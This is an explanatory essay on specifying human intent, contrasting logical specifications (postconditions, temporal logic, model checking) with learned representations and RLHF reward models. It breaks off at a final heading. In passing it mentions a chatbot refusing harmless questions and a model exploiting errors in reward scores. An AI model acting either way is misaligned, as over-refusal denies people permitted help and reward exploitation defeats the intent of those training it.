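# Formal semantics and learned representations as ways of specifying human intent

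## What does it take to specify what someone intends?

Specifying intent means stating what a person wants from a machine in a form that the machine can act on. A person can do this by writing a program that sets out every step, or by stating only the result and leaving the steps to the machine. One way to state the result is in a logic, a language whose formulas are true or false under exactly defined conditions. Another is to describe it in ordinary English and rely on a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples, to have learned what such descriptions mean.

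The logical route uses formal semantics, the study of meaning using logic and mathematics. Linguists use it to determine when an English sentence is true, and computer scientists use it to define what a formula or a line of code means. A request written in a language with a formal semantics is a formal specification, and a program can check whether a result satisfies it. Formal verification is machine-checked proof that a system satisfies its specification.

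The other route uses learned representations, the numerical states by which a trained network encodes words, sentences and situations. These form as training adjusts the numbers inside the network, rather than being written by hand. A language model is a network trained on very large amounts of text, and instruction following is its ability to carry out requests made in plain language. Semantic parsing connects everyday language to the logical route by automatically translating sentences into logical forms, database queries or programs.

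### Wants, words and specifications

A person's intent is the set of outcomes they would accept as what they wanted. These outcomes meet all of the person's conditions, including ones they never stated. The instruction is the words they used. The specification is the formula, text, or scoring function learned by a network that separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour for the machine. The instruction and the specification can be the same words, as when someone types a request to a chatbot.

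Specialists disagree about what the word "specification" covers. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports on a September 2025 seminar where some researchers kept the word for descriptions of a program's expected behaviour, while others applied it to nearly every software artefact, including code. The participants decided to discuss the properties of specifications instead, such as how formal or readable one is. They also noted that prompts, the plain-language requests people type to language models, now commonly serve as specifications.

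According to Analytics India Magazine, safety researchers at the AI company DeepMind distinguished between an "ideal" specification (what the designer wants), a "design" specification (the blueprint for building the system) and a "revealed" specification (how the system behaves). A system can follow its blueprint perfectly and still disappoint the designer if the blueprint doesn't capture what the designer wanted.

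Grice's (1975) *Logic and Conversation* is a classic philosophical treatment of the gap between what people want and what they say. It distinguishes what a speaker says from what the speaker implicates, or conveys without saying. In one example, someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker may mean that the friend is the sort of person to give in to temptation, or that his colleagues are treacherous, but has said neither. On Grice's account, listeners can work out what is meant because they assume that the speaker is being cooperative and contributing what the purpose of the exchange requires, and they look for a meaning that fits this assumption.

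Requests often rely on the hearer to cooperate by working out what the speaker wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives the example of "Could you close the door?", which is phrased as a question, though hearers usually close the door rather than answer yes. Grice extended this expectation of cooperation to actions. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. It is less clear how far the theory could guide a machine. The encyclopedia notes that some critics find Grice's maxims of cooperation too undeveloped to explain many of the cases they should cover.

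Even what a speaker says takes some interpretation. Grice's example, "He is in the grip of a vice", leaves open who "he" is and whether he has a bad habit or a hand stuck in a tool. Intent also includes conditions that are neither said nor hinted at, and nobody could list them all. The philosopher John Searle imagined a diner who orders steak with fried potatoes and receives the steak encased in concrete. The diner would reject it, although nothing in the order rules out concrete and it would be odd to say the diner hinted that there should be none.

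Programmers leave out more mundane things. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (2026), a benchmark for coding assistants, includes requests that omit details team members take for granted, such as the sort order, the names of database tables, and whether to change a list in place or return a new copy. The requests instead use phrases like "the usual fields" and "like before", which only a colleague would understand.

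### Removing duplicates

Even a very small request can be ambiguous. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". If the list is 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the keep-one reading keeps one copy of each number and gives 1, 2, 3, 4. The drop-all reading removes every number that occurs more than once and gives 1, 3, 4. The example comes from HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems for testing models that write code. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that the problem's description fits both readings, and that its writer wanted 1, 3, 4.

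The keep-one reading still leaves open which copy to keep. Wolfram's *DeleteDuplicates* documents a function that keeps the first. The standard function in Common Lisp keeps the last. According to the manual page ACL2's *Remove-duplicates*, it returns 1, 3, 2, 4 on this list.

A formula can settle the matter. A postcondition is a formula that must be true of a program's output whenever the program finishes, and Lahiri offers one for the drop-all reading. Write c(x) for the number of times x occurs in the input. The postcondition then has two clauses:

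- for every x in the output, c(x) = 1;
- every x in the input with c(x) = 1 is in the output.

The list 1, 2, 3, 4 fails because it contains 2 and c(2) = 2. The list 1, 3, 4 passes both clauses. A computer can run this check without information about who asked or why, because the person who wrote the formula had to notice that there was a choice and make it then.

A language model has only the text of the request and any accompanying context, so where these leave a gap, its answer relies on what was usual in its training data. Lahiri reports that the typical response is a one-line function that keeps the first copy of each number. Anthropic's *How to remove duplicates from a list in Python* (2025), a guide with code by the company's model Claude, gives several methods for doing the same thing and never mentions the possibility of dropping every copy of a repeated number.

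Keeping one copy of each number is a reasonable guess, since most people who type the request probably want that. Suppose nine in ten do. A system that always keeps one copy then fails the tenth person every time, however well it programs. Context can improve the guess. For a list of user records with time stamps, the code in Anthropic's guide keeps each user's latest record, which is very likely what the list's owner wants. But unless the request or its context shows what the tenth person wants, the system cannot learn it from training on other people's requests.

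Asking questions can recover intent that a request leaves out. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) took clear programming problems and removed the goal, removed a technical condition, or replaced a precise term with a vague one such as "clean up". GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved 89 percent of the problems after clarification and 9 percent without it. Much of that gap follows from the design, because reviewers checked that nobody could solve the altered problems without making assumptions. Stronger evidence comes from tests in which models could question a simulated user. The best of eleven models, GPT5-Coder, recovered 95 percent of the missing conditions, on average within the first two turns of the dialogue. Most models had more trouble with vague terms than with missing information.

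A model also has to detect when a question is worth asking. *ClarEval* contains only ambiguous requests, while *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) mixes them with clear ones. In the second paper, about half of the requirements that earlier-generation models, including Claude 3.5, labelled ambiguous were clear.

### Too loose and too strict

We can describe exactly how a specification goes wrong by comparing two sets of behaviours. Let I be the set that the person would accept, and S the set that the specification admits. A behaviour may be a single output for a given input, or everything a robot does in an afternoon. The specification is too loose if S contains a behaviour outside I, and too strict if I contains a behaviour outside S. It matches the intent if and only if S = I.

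Suppose the person wants 1, 3, 4, in that order and with no repeats. Then I has only one member for this input. The table compares five conditions someone might place on the output.

| Condition on the output | Admits 1, 3, 4? | Unwanted outputs it admits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the formula "true") | Yes | Any list whatever | Too loose |
| It has as many distinct values as the input | No | 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 | Too loose and too strict |
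| Every number in it occurs exactly once in the input | Yes | The empty list | Too loose |
| The same, and it contains every number that occurs exactly once in the input | Yes | 4, 3, 1 or 1, 1, 3, 4 | Too loose |
| It lists the numbers that occur exactly once in the input, each once, in their original order | Yes | None | Exact match |

GPT-4 produced the conditions in the second and third rows for Endres and colleagues, one for each reading of the request. The condition that counts distinct values was meant for the keep-one reading, but it fails even there because it accepts the original list with nothing removed. Lahiri's postcondition, in the fourth row, is based on the right reading but still accepts a list in the wrong order and a list with a repeated 1. The gap is easy to miss, perhaps because few programmers would write code that returned 1, 1, 3, 4.

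The exact match in the last row holds only for this person. Someone who does not care about order would accept all six arrangements of 1, 3 and 4. The same condition is too strict for them because it rejects five of those arrangements. Adding detail to a specification shrinks S, which helps only if the answers it removes are unwanted.

Researchers also describe these faults in other terms. Lahiri calls a specification "sound" if it does not reject valid programs and "complete" if it rejects incorrect ones, but other authors use these words differently, so "too strict" and "too loose" are safer. One speaker at the seminar that Chechik and colleagues document explained that when a checker screens programs proposed by a language model, a specification that is too strict blocks good programs and one that is too loose lets bad ones through.

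Learned models have both faults too. A reward model is a network trained on human judgements to score how good a response is. Its S is the set of responses that score above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold removes responses from S, which may make the model less loose but risks making it more strict. No threshold gives the right S if the scores are in the wrong order. If nearly all the human judges had the keep-one reading in mind, the model would score 1, 2, 3, 4 above 1, 3, 4. For the person who wanted 1, 3, 4, any threshold between the two scores would make the model both too loose and too strict. A language model that acts on a request directly also has an S, which is whatever it treats as fulfilling the request. When a chatbot refuses a harmless question because it resembles a dangerous one, its S is too strict.

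### Three yardsticks

The comparison between logic and learned meaning depends on how closely S matches I in the cases a person foresaw, what happens in cases nobody foresaw, and whether anyone can check the match.

Both approaches can work well for cases the writer has foreseen. Someone who has thought about repeated numbers and order can write the condition in the last row of the table, or can tell a language model in one sentence to drop every number that occurs more than once and keep the rest in their original order. But someone writing the formula has to settle each point, whereas the model fills in what the writer skipped.

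The two routes can give different results in cases the user did not foresee. Suppose the list turns out to contain words, including "Apple" and "apple". Lahiri's two clauses, run in Python, treat these as different words that each occur once, and so require both in the output. This result is definite and predictable, but probably wrong for a shopping list. Given the other items, a language model may well ignore the capitalization. It may also do so for a list of passwords, where capitalization matters, and there is no written rule from which the user could have foreseen the mistake.

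Checking involves two comparisons. The first is between a program and its specification. Tests check this for finitely many inputs and proofs for all of them, and the tools for both are mature. The second is between the specification and the intent, for which, according to Lahiri, the user is the only oracle. Experts can also miss gaps in a specification. Lahiri describes a formal specification, also by GPT-4, for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the output to appear in both lists and none to appear twice, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". But an empty output satisfies it for any two input lists. An automated test of the specification exposed the gap, and changing an "if" to "if and only if" fixed it.

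Someone who can read logic can check a formula clause by clause against what they want. A learned representation has no clauses, so the user can instead try cases and see whether the results are acceptable. Anyone can do this without special training, but each trial tests only one case.

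## How does logic fix the meaning of an instruction?

Logic fixes what a formula means by fixing its truth conditions, the circumstances in which it is true. Logicians state these conditions using models. A model in this sense consists of a set of individuals and, for each word, the set of individuals it applies to. "John walks and sings" is true in a model if John is in both the set of walkers and the set of singers. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every model in which the first is true. "John walks and sings" therefore entails "John walks", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011).

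### Meaning from parts

According to the principle of compositionality, the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine what the whole means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives a mathematical version that goes back to the logician Richard Montague. Let F be a rule of grammar that combines the expressions e₁ to eₖ, and let m be the function that assigns meanings. For every such rule there must be an operation G on meanings with

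m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ)).

In "walks and sings", a grammatical rule joins two verbs with "and", and a matching rule for meaning picks out the individuals who do both. A short list of words and rules like these gives a meaning to endlessly many formulas, including ones nobody has written before, and a computer can work out each meaning.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* points out that the meaning of a sentence in a compositional language cannot depend directly on the speaker's intentions or on what came earlier in the conversation. People can therefore apply a formula without guessing what its writer had in mind, but any condition the writer forgot will be missing from its meaning.

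Scholars disagree about whether English is compositional, and idioms are the most obvious possible exceptions. The principle is also weaker than it looks, because the linguist Theo Janssen proved that almost any assignment of meanings can be made compositional if the theorist may rewrite the grammar to fit. Logics and programming languages avoid the dispute because their designers define the grammar themselves, often to match the meanings.

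Montague thought English could be treated the same way. He wrote in 1970 that there was "no important theoretical difference between natural languages and the artificial languages of logicians", and that a single mathematical theory could cover both. Six years earlier, he had thought a systematic study of ordinary English would be either extremely laborious or impossible. He supported his new view with explicit grammars for fragments of English, which paired every rule of grammar with a rule of meaning. Semanticists have mostly stopped writing such fragments and now study particular constructions, so the evidence for his thesis consists of many successes with parts of English rather than a complete grammar.

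### One sentence, step by step

"Every baby is sleeping" shows how the method works. Its derivation follows the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy for "Every man is singing". ∀x means "for every x", the arrow means "if … then", and λ marks an empty slot.

1. "Baby" stands for the set of babies and "sleeping" for the set of sleepers. Their symbols are baby and sleep.
2. "Every" stands for λP λQ ∀x[P(x) → Q(x)]. This is a function with slots for two sets, P and Q. With both slots full, it gives "true" if everything in P is also in Q.
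3. Combining "every" with "baby" fills the first slot: λQ ∀x[baby(x) → Q(x)].
4. Combining the result with "is sleeping" fills the other slot: ∀x[baby(x) → sleep(x)].

The final formula is true exactly when no baby is awake, so it is true of a house with no babies. This may surprise people who take the English sentence to imply that there is at least one. A writer who wants that implication has to add it as a separate clause.

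Some sentences lead to more than one formula. "Every man loves a woman" can mean that each man loves some woman or other, or that there is one woman whom they all love. With ∃y for "there is at least one y" and ∧ for "and", the two readings are:

- some woman or other: ∀x[man(x) → ∃y[woman(y) ∧ love(x, y)]]
- the same woman: ∃y[woman(y) ∧ ∀x[man(x) → love(x, y)]]

In a model with two men who each love a different woman and nobody else, the "some woman or other" formula is true and the "same woman" formula is false. Logicians call this a difference in scope, meaning how much of the formula each quantifier governs. Montague obtained both readings by building the sentence in two different orders. For the "same woman" reading, he began with "Every man loves him₁", where "him₁" is a placeholder, and then replaced the placeholder with "a woman", which puts ∃y on the outside. Many linguists disliked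 the placeholder and found other ways to derive the same two formulas.

The instruction "A technician must inspect every lift" may require one technician to inspect all the lifts, or allow a different one for each. People can write the sentence in English without noticing the ambiguity. In logic, each reading has its own formula, so anyone who writes the instruction as a formula has to choose between them.

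### From statements to commands

Instructions are usually commands, and a command such as "go to the kitchen" is neither true nor false. Vranas (2008), in *New Foundations for Imperative Logic I*, therefore works with satisfaction and violation instead of truth and falsity. Someone satisfies "kiss me and hug me" by doing both. Fine (2018), in *Compliance and Command I*, similarly takes the meaning of a command to be the actions that comply with or contravene it. A formal specification works in the same way, since the set S of behaviours it admits contains whatever counts as compliance.

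Linguists disagree about whether this is enough for commands in ordinary language. Charlow, in *The Meaning of Imperatives*, finds nothing close to a consensus and argues that conditions of fulfilment don't account for all the evidence. The imperative form can also give permission ("go ahead, take the day off") or express a wish ("get well soon!"). Roberts (2023), in *Imperatives in dynamic pragmatics*, deals with this by separating content from use. On her account, the content of an imperative is what the hearer would have to do to carry it out, and the context determines whether it is an order or a suggestion.

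The disagreement matters less for specifications, because verification tools treat every formula in a specification as a requirement. It matters again when someone translates English into logic and has to decide whether "you can use the back door" is a rule or an offer. Logics of obligation and permission have separate operators for the two.

### Sorting a list

Specifications for programs that take an input and return an output usually pair a postcondition with a precondition, which is a formula that must be true of the input. For instance, a program that merges two sorted lists may have the precondition that both lists are sorted, and if either isn't, the specification guarantees nothing about the output.

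Sorting is the standard example. *Specifications in Practice*, a course text for the proof assistant Lean, defines a correct sorting program for numbers with two clauses. For every input list:

- the output is in non-decreasing order;
- the output is a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same numbers the same number of times.

For the input 3, 1, 2, 1, the only output that passes is 1, 1, 2, 3. A course at Pomona College gives the same definition in Coq, another proof assistant.

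Without the permutation clause, the specification accepts useless outputs. An empty list passes because it contains no two numbers in the wrong order. The University of Washington's *Another classic mis-specification* describes a program that ignores the values in its input and writes 1 in the first position, 2 in the second and so on. It turns 3, 1, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 3, 4, which is sorted but is not a rearrangement of the input.

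It is easy to misstate in English what a formula allows. *Specifications in Practice* says in its commentary that an empty list would pass if only the permutation clause remained, but an empty list is not a permutation of 3, 1, 2, 1. The unchanged input would wrongly pass instead. The formula correctly rejects the empty list, and Lean can confirm this. The same text has Lean check that 1, 2 is not a permutation of 1, 2, 3.

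Specifications that are too loose also occur outside textbooks. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, inspected a random sample of specifications that language models had translated between verification languages and found a handful with trivial solutions. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) examined 50 cases where postconditions written by GPT-5 or Claude 4.5 passed tests on a correct program but failed to catch a deliberately broken one. In 78 percent of them, the condition on the return value was too weak. The researchers chose only cases with this failure, so the figure shows where postconditions are too weak, not how often.

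When a list contains records instead of numbers, even the two-clause definition doesn't determine the order of records with the same key. In a version from UT Austin, if one record precedes another, then either they have the same key or the first comes earlier in the sort order. Two people named Smith can therefore appear in either order in a list sorted by surname. Keeping them in their original order requires another clause that specifies a "stable" sort.

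A verifier can reveal such a gap. *Djinnlang* (2026) presents a language for writing specifications that a language model then implements. Proving in this language that sorting has only one possible result requires proving that the ordering is total, which means, among other things, that two different items never tie. Whole numbers meet this condition, and the verifier flags data types that don't.

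### Instructions that unfold over time

A postcondition describes the end of a computation, but many instructions are also about what happens along the way. Suppose a household robot is told, "Go to the kitchen, and stay out of the nursery while the baby sleeps." If it crosses the nursery while the baby is asleep, it has disobeyed, even if it ends up in the kitchen.

Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for specifying programs, can express this. Its formulas describe runs, which are endless sequences of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Each state determines which atoms, or basic statements, are true at that moment. Every atom is a formula. If φ and ψ are formulas, so are ¬φ ("not φ"), φ ∧ ψ, φ → ψ, G φ ("always φ"), F φ ("eventually φ") and φ U ψ ("φ until ψ"). The full logic also has an operator for "in the next state".

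An atom is true at position i if it is true in state sᵢ, and "not", "and" and "if … then" work as usual. The temporal operators have these truth conditions:

- G φ is true at i if φ is true at every position from i onwards.
- F φ is true at i if φ is true at some position from i onwards.
- φ U ψ is true at i if ψ is true at some position j, with j ≥ i, and φ is true at every position from i up to but not including j.

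A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0.

The robot's instruction needs three atoms. Let k be "the robot is in the kitchen", n "the robot is in the nursery" and b "the baby is asleep". One formalisation is

F k ∧ G(b → ¬n).

In words, the robot is in the kitchen at some point and is never in the nursery while the baby is asleep. The table shows whether each of four short runs satisfies the formula. The last state of each run repeats forever.

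| Run | States | F k | G(b → ¬n) | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | hall, asleep; kitchen, asleep | True | True | Yes |
| Shortcut | hall, asleep; nursery, asleep; kitchen, asleep | True | False | No |
| Nap | nursery, awake; nursery, asleep; kitchen, asleep | True | False | No |
| Idle | hall, awake | False | True | No |

The Nap run breaks the rule because the baby falls asleep while the robot is already in the room. The robot leaves at once, which most parents would accept, so the formula is too strict. It is also too loose, because F k sets no deadline and a robot that arrives a week later still complies.

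In the Idle run, G(b → ¬n) is true only because its condition, that the baby is asleep, never arises. For a conditional command, Vranas would use a third value here, "avoided", because the robot has neither satisfied nor violated it. A tool that checks only for violations can ignore the difference between "satisfied" and "avoided", but it matters to someone who wants to know how well the robot behaves around sleeping babies, because the Idle run provides no evidence about that.

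The word "while" is ambiguous too. It may cover every nap or only the present one. If the baby is asleep now, ¬n U ¬b covers the present nap by requiring the robot to stay out of the nursery until the baby wakes. If the baby wakes and falls asleep again, and the robot then goes in, this satisfies ¬n U ¬b but violates G(b → ¬n). The "until" formula is also false if the baby never wakes, even if the robot always stays out. A weaker version of "until" removes the requirement that the baby wake, but the writer has to know to use it.

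### Checking every case

A model checker is a program that takes a formula and a description of a system and searches for a run of the system that violates the formula. With three rooms and a baby who is either asleep or awake, the description has six states. One standard method builds an automaton, a simple abstract machine, that accepts exactly the violating runs. It then looks for a run that both the automaton and the system allow. Runs are endless, but the search finishes because if a finite system can violate the formula, it can do so in a run that eventually repeats a loop forever.

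Suppose the robot's program lets it enter the nursery only when the baby is awake, and the description allows the baby to fall asleep at any moment. The checker will produce a counterexample like the Nap run. The designer can ban the robot from the nursery altogether, or add the assumption that the baby never falls asleep while the robot is in the room or on its way in. With that assumption the check succeeds, and because the assumption is written down, readers can see that it is unrealistic and object to it.

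Model checkers work best on systems with finitely many states. Lists can be any length, so showing that a sorting program is correct calls for a proof. In a proof assistant, a person or a language model writes the proof and a program checks every step. *Specifications in Practice* does this for insertion sort, which sorts all but the first number and then inserts that number where it belongs. The proof shows that inserting a number into a sorted list leaves the list sorted and adds only that number. Since the empty list is already sorted, the result follows for lists of one number, then two, and so on for every length.

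Testing can't give this kind of guarantee. Bursuc and colleagues mention a security flaw that survived for 25 years in Bash, a widely used command program. Proofs used to take too much labour for most software, but language models are changing that. In 2025, off-the-shelf models could write both a program and its proof for 82 percent of the benchmark's specifications in the verification language Dafny and 27 percent of those in Lean. Adding a description in English made no significant difference. The specifications evidently contained enough information for the models to satisfy them, but this doesn't show that they captured what people wanted.

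Logic also makes contradictions detectable. Suppose the parents add two more requests: the baby should always be asleep, G b, and the robot should look in on the nursery at some point, F n. Each is reasonable on its own, but a program can prove that no run satisfies both of them together with G(b → ¬n). Assumptions about the house need the same check. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if the assumptions conflict, a proof that the robot is safe is worthless.

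### What the formula leaves open

All of these guarantees depend on the atomic propositions. The logic takes the truth of n in each state as given, so it doesn't settle whether a robot with one wheel over the threshold is in the nursery. A sensor or a person has to determine that, and linking words to things is a separate problem.

Other gaps come from facts that nobody wrote down. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two founders of the logical approach to AI, described what they named the frame problem. Suppose there is a rule that after the robot moves to the kitchen, it is there. It doesn't follow from this rule that the baby is still asleep, or that the nursery still has a door. In the simplest approach, someone has to add a separate rule for each property that each action doesn't change. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that could mean nearly 100,000 rules.

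Logicians have good technical solutions to this problem. Raymond Reiter's 1991 solution lists, for each property, all the actions that can change it, and assumes that nothing else does. This makes the rules manageable, but they depend on the lists being complete. If nobody lists vacuuming as an action that can wake a baby, the rules will imply that a sleeping baby stays asleep when someone vacuums nearby.

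Specifications face a similar difficulty, because a person usually wants most of the world left as it was. The robot's formula allows the robot to reach the kitchen by breaking down the door. Similarly, a program can return the right answer but damage other data. Dafny makes programmers declare which existing objects a procedure may modify, which rules out many such side effects. Some of the gaps in *POSTCONDBENCH* were missing conditions on what happened to an object's stored data. A blanket clause such as "change nothing else" works for a computer's memory, where the list of things that could change is known. In a house, the clause would be too strict to satisfy, since even a careful robot uses electricity and wears the carpet.

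The qualification problem, also due to McCarthy, is that no list of exceptions to a rule is ever complete. Turning the key starts the car, unless the battery is flat, the tank is empty or there is a potato in the exhaust pipe. Some logics allow rules that hold "normally", so that a conclusion stands until something abnormal turns up. The writer then doesn't have to list every exception in advance, but someone still has to specify what counts as abnormal.

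The same problem arises in specifying what people want. G(b → ¬n) requires the robot to stay out of the nursery while the baby sleeps, even when the nursery is on fire. The writer can add an atom f for "there is a fire in the nursery" and change the clause to G((b ∧ ¬f) → ¬n). The robot may then enter during a fire, but nothing requires it to. If there is no fire, the robot must still stay out, even when the sleeping baby has a blanket over its face.

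## How does a neural network learn what an instruction means?

A neural network can learn that a blanket over a sleeping baby's face is dangerous without anyone giving it a rule about blankets. Its training text includes many sentences that mention babies, blankets and danger, and the patterns in those sentences affect how it responds to a new request.

### Words and their company

The idea that a word's use reveals its meaning is older than neural networks. According to the distributional hypothesis, words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Distributional Semantics* credits the American linguist Zellig Harris with making this hypothesis explicit in 1954. *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) describes his example of "oculist", "eye-doctor" and "lawyer". The first two words occur in almost the same contexts,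 while "lawyer" shares only some of them. Someone with a lot of text and no dictionary could therefore work out that an oculist is an eye-doctor.

The British linguist J. R. Firth made a similar point when he wrote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Researchers usually cite Firth and Harris together, but Brunila and LaViolette found that their theories differ. Harris wanted to analyse language without reference to anything outside it, while Firth also counted the situation, including objects and non-verbal actions, as part of a word's context. A network trained only on text is closer to Harris's approach, and researchers disagree about whether text alone can settle what words refer to. Harris warned that a shared context doesn't guarantee a shared meaning. For example, someone who says they "bumped into a pole" may have hit a post or met a Polish person.

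### Counting contexts

The hypothesis can be expressed in numbers by counting which words appear near each other. Suppose, with invented counts, that a small collection of text yields 48 pairs, each containing a word and another word near it.

| Word | near "glasses" | near "court" | near "the" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oculist | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| eye-doctor | 6 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| lawyer | 3 | 9 | 12 | 24 |
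| Total | 12 | 12 | 24 | 48 |

"Oculist" and "lawyer" each occur near "glasses" three times. But "lawyer" is three times as common in this text, so three is a lot for "oculist" and few for "lawyer". Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. It compares how often a word w and a context c occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c))] = log [#(w, c) × N / (#(w) × #(c))]

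Here # is a count and N is the total number of pairs. With logarithms to base 2:

- PMI(oculist, glasses) = log₂(3 × 48 / (8 × 12)) = log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.58
- PMI(lawyer, glasses) = log₂(3 × 48 / (24 × 12)) = log₂ 0.5 = −1

A positive value means the pair is more common than it would be by chance. The three values for a word form a vector, or list of numbers. "Oculist" has the vector (0.58, −1, 0), and "eye-doctor" has the same vector although it is twice as common. "Lawyer" has (−1, 0.58, 0). The context "the" gets 0 in every row, so a word that occurs near everything doesn't affect the comparison.

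For real text the table is enormous, and most of its pairs never occur. Word2vec, a program from 2013, produced much shorter vectors by learning to distinguish word-context pairs in the text from random pairs. It gave every word a vector w and every context a vector c, estimated the probability that a pair came from the text as σ(w·c), and adjusted the vectors to improve these estimates. The dot product w·c is the sum of the products of matching entries, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability.

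*Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, by Levy and Goldberg, derives the best dot products for this game. Suppose the program draws one random pair for each real one. "Oculist" and "glasses" occur together three times in the text and, on average, 8 × 12 / 48 = 2 times among the random pairs. The best estimate of the probability that such a pair is real is therefore 3/5. σ(x) equals 3/5 when x is the natural logarithm of 3/2, so the best dot product is again the PMI. With k random pairs for each real one, it is PMI(w, c) − log k. Word2vec therefore implicitly factorises a PMI table. It fits two smaller tables, one of word vectors and one of context vectors, whose products reproduce the large one. The match is exact only if the vectors are long enough. On English Wikipedia, with 1,000 numbers in each vector, Levy and Goldberg found that the program fell 6 to 7 percent short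 of the best possible value of its objective.

### One word, many representations

Word2vec's embeddings are static: each word has a single vector, so "vice" has the same vector whether it means the clamp or the bad habit. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) explains that in later, contextual methods, a word usually has more than one vector.

Most current language models are transformers, networks that produce contextual representations by mixing vectors together. The text first becomes a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts with a fixed vector, much like one from word2vec, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In every layer, an operation called attention updates the vector xᵢ at position i. In simplified form, the new vector is

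xᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W xⱼ.

The weight aᵢⱼ determines how much the token at position j contributes, and W is a table of numbers set during training. In a language model, j runs only over position i and the positions before it. Words after "vice" therefore can't change its vector, although their own vectors can depend on it.

In a toy example, each word's vector has two numbers, the first for tools and the second for morals. "Vice" starts as (1, 1), "carpenter" as (2, 0) and "priest" as (0, 2). Suppose that W changes nothing and that "vice" gives half its attention to itself and half to the person in the sentence. In "The carpenter tightened the vice", its new vector is (1, 1) + ½(1, 1) + ½(2, 0) = (2.5, 1.5). In "The priest condemned the vice", it is (1.5, 2.5). Real vectors have thousands of numbers, few of which are so easy to interpret, and the network repeats the mixing many times.

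The network is trained to predict the next token, without labels for the senses of "vice". The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. After "The carpenter tightened the vice and picked up the", a network that gives "saw" a higher probability than "cigarette" will tend to have a lower penalty. Training adjusts all the network's numbers to reduce the penalty, so it favours vectors that distinguish the clamp from the habit.

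The learned route's greatest advantage over logic is that a network can represent the same word differently in each phrase. Someone writing a formula has to create a separate symbol for each sense of "vice" and choose between them. They also have to define "recent" as a number of days, and the number that suits recent emails won't suit recent ice ages. A network can also learn unstated defaults from text. Text about restaurants often describes steaks on plates and hardly ever steaks encased in concrete, so a network will give the concrete steak a tiny probability although nobody wrote a rule against it. However, people seldom write down what they consider obvious, so a default will be easier to learn if writers mention it in passing or complain when someone breaks it.

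### From predicting text to following instructions

A network that predicts text well may still be bad at doing what it is told. On a web page, "Write a short story about a bear" might come from a list of homework exercises, and then the likeliest continuation is the next exercise. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, made this mismatch their starting point. They worked at the AI company OpenAI, and turned its text predictor GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT in three steps:

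1. Demonstrations. Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers continued GPT-3's training on about 13,000 prompts with such responses. The model was still predicting the next token, but now it was the next token of a helpful answer. Researchers call this kind of training instruction tuning.
2. Comparisons. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs to predict which response people would prefer.
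3. Reinforcement learning. InstructGPT wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted InstructGPT to raise the scores.

The contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses over GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers over GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT could also follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. This suggests that the three steps mostly drew on what the network had already learned from predicting text.

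### Turning preferences into scores

The reward model gives each response a single number, r. Ouyang and colleagues related these numbers to the contractors' choices with a formula that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B),

and the loss for each pair is −log σ(r_preferred − r_other).

Suppose that, given a request to remove duplicates from a list, program A follows the keep-one reading and program B follows the drop-all reading. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the predicted probability that a judge prefers A is σ(1) ≈ 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the judge prefers A and 1.31 if the judge prefers B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average loss. If nine in ten judges prefer A, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.9, which requires A's score to exceed B's by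 ln 9 ≈ 2.2.

At this stage the minority is still visible, since the gap corresponds to nine in ten rather than everyone. Reinforcement learning can make it almost disappear. For a prompt x and a response y, it maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

Here π is the probability of the response under the new model, which is being trained, and π₀ is its probability under the old model, from the demonstration step. The second term penalises the new model for moving away from the old one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the old model wrote A and B equally often, the best new model writes A nine times as often as B when β = 1, and 81 times as often when β = 0.5. The scores are the same in both cases, so how often the tenth person gets what they wanted depends on a setting that has nothing to do with their intent. Separately, a model can learn to exploit mistakes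 in the scores.

### A specification without a cut-off

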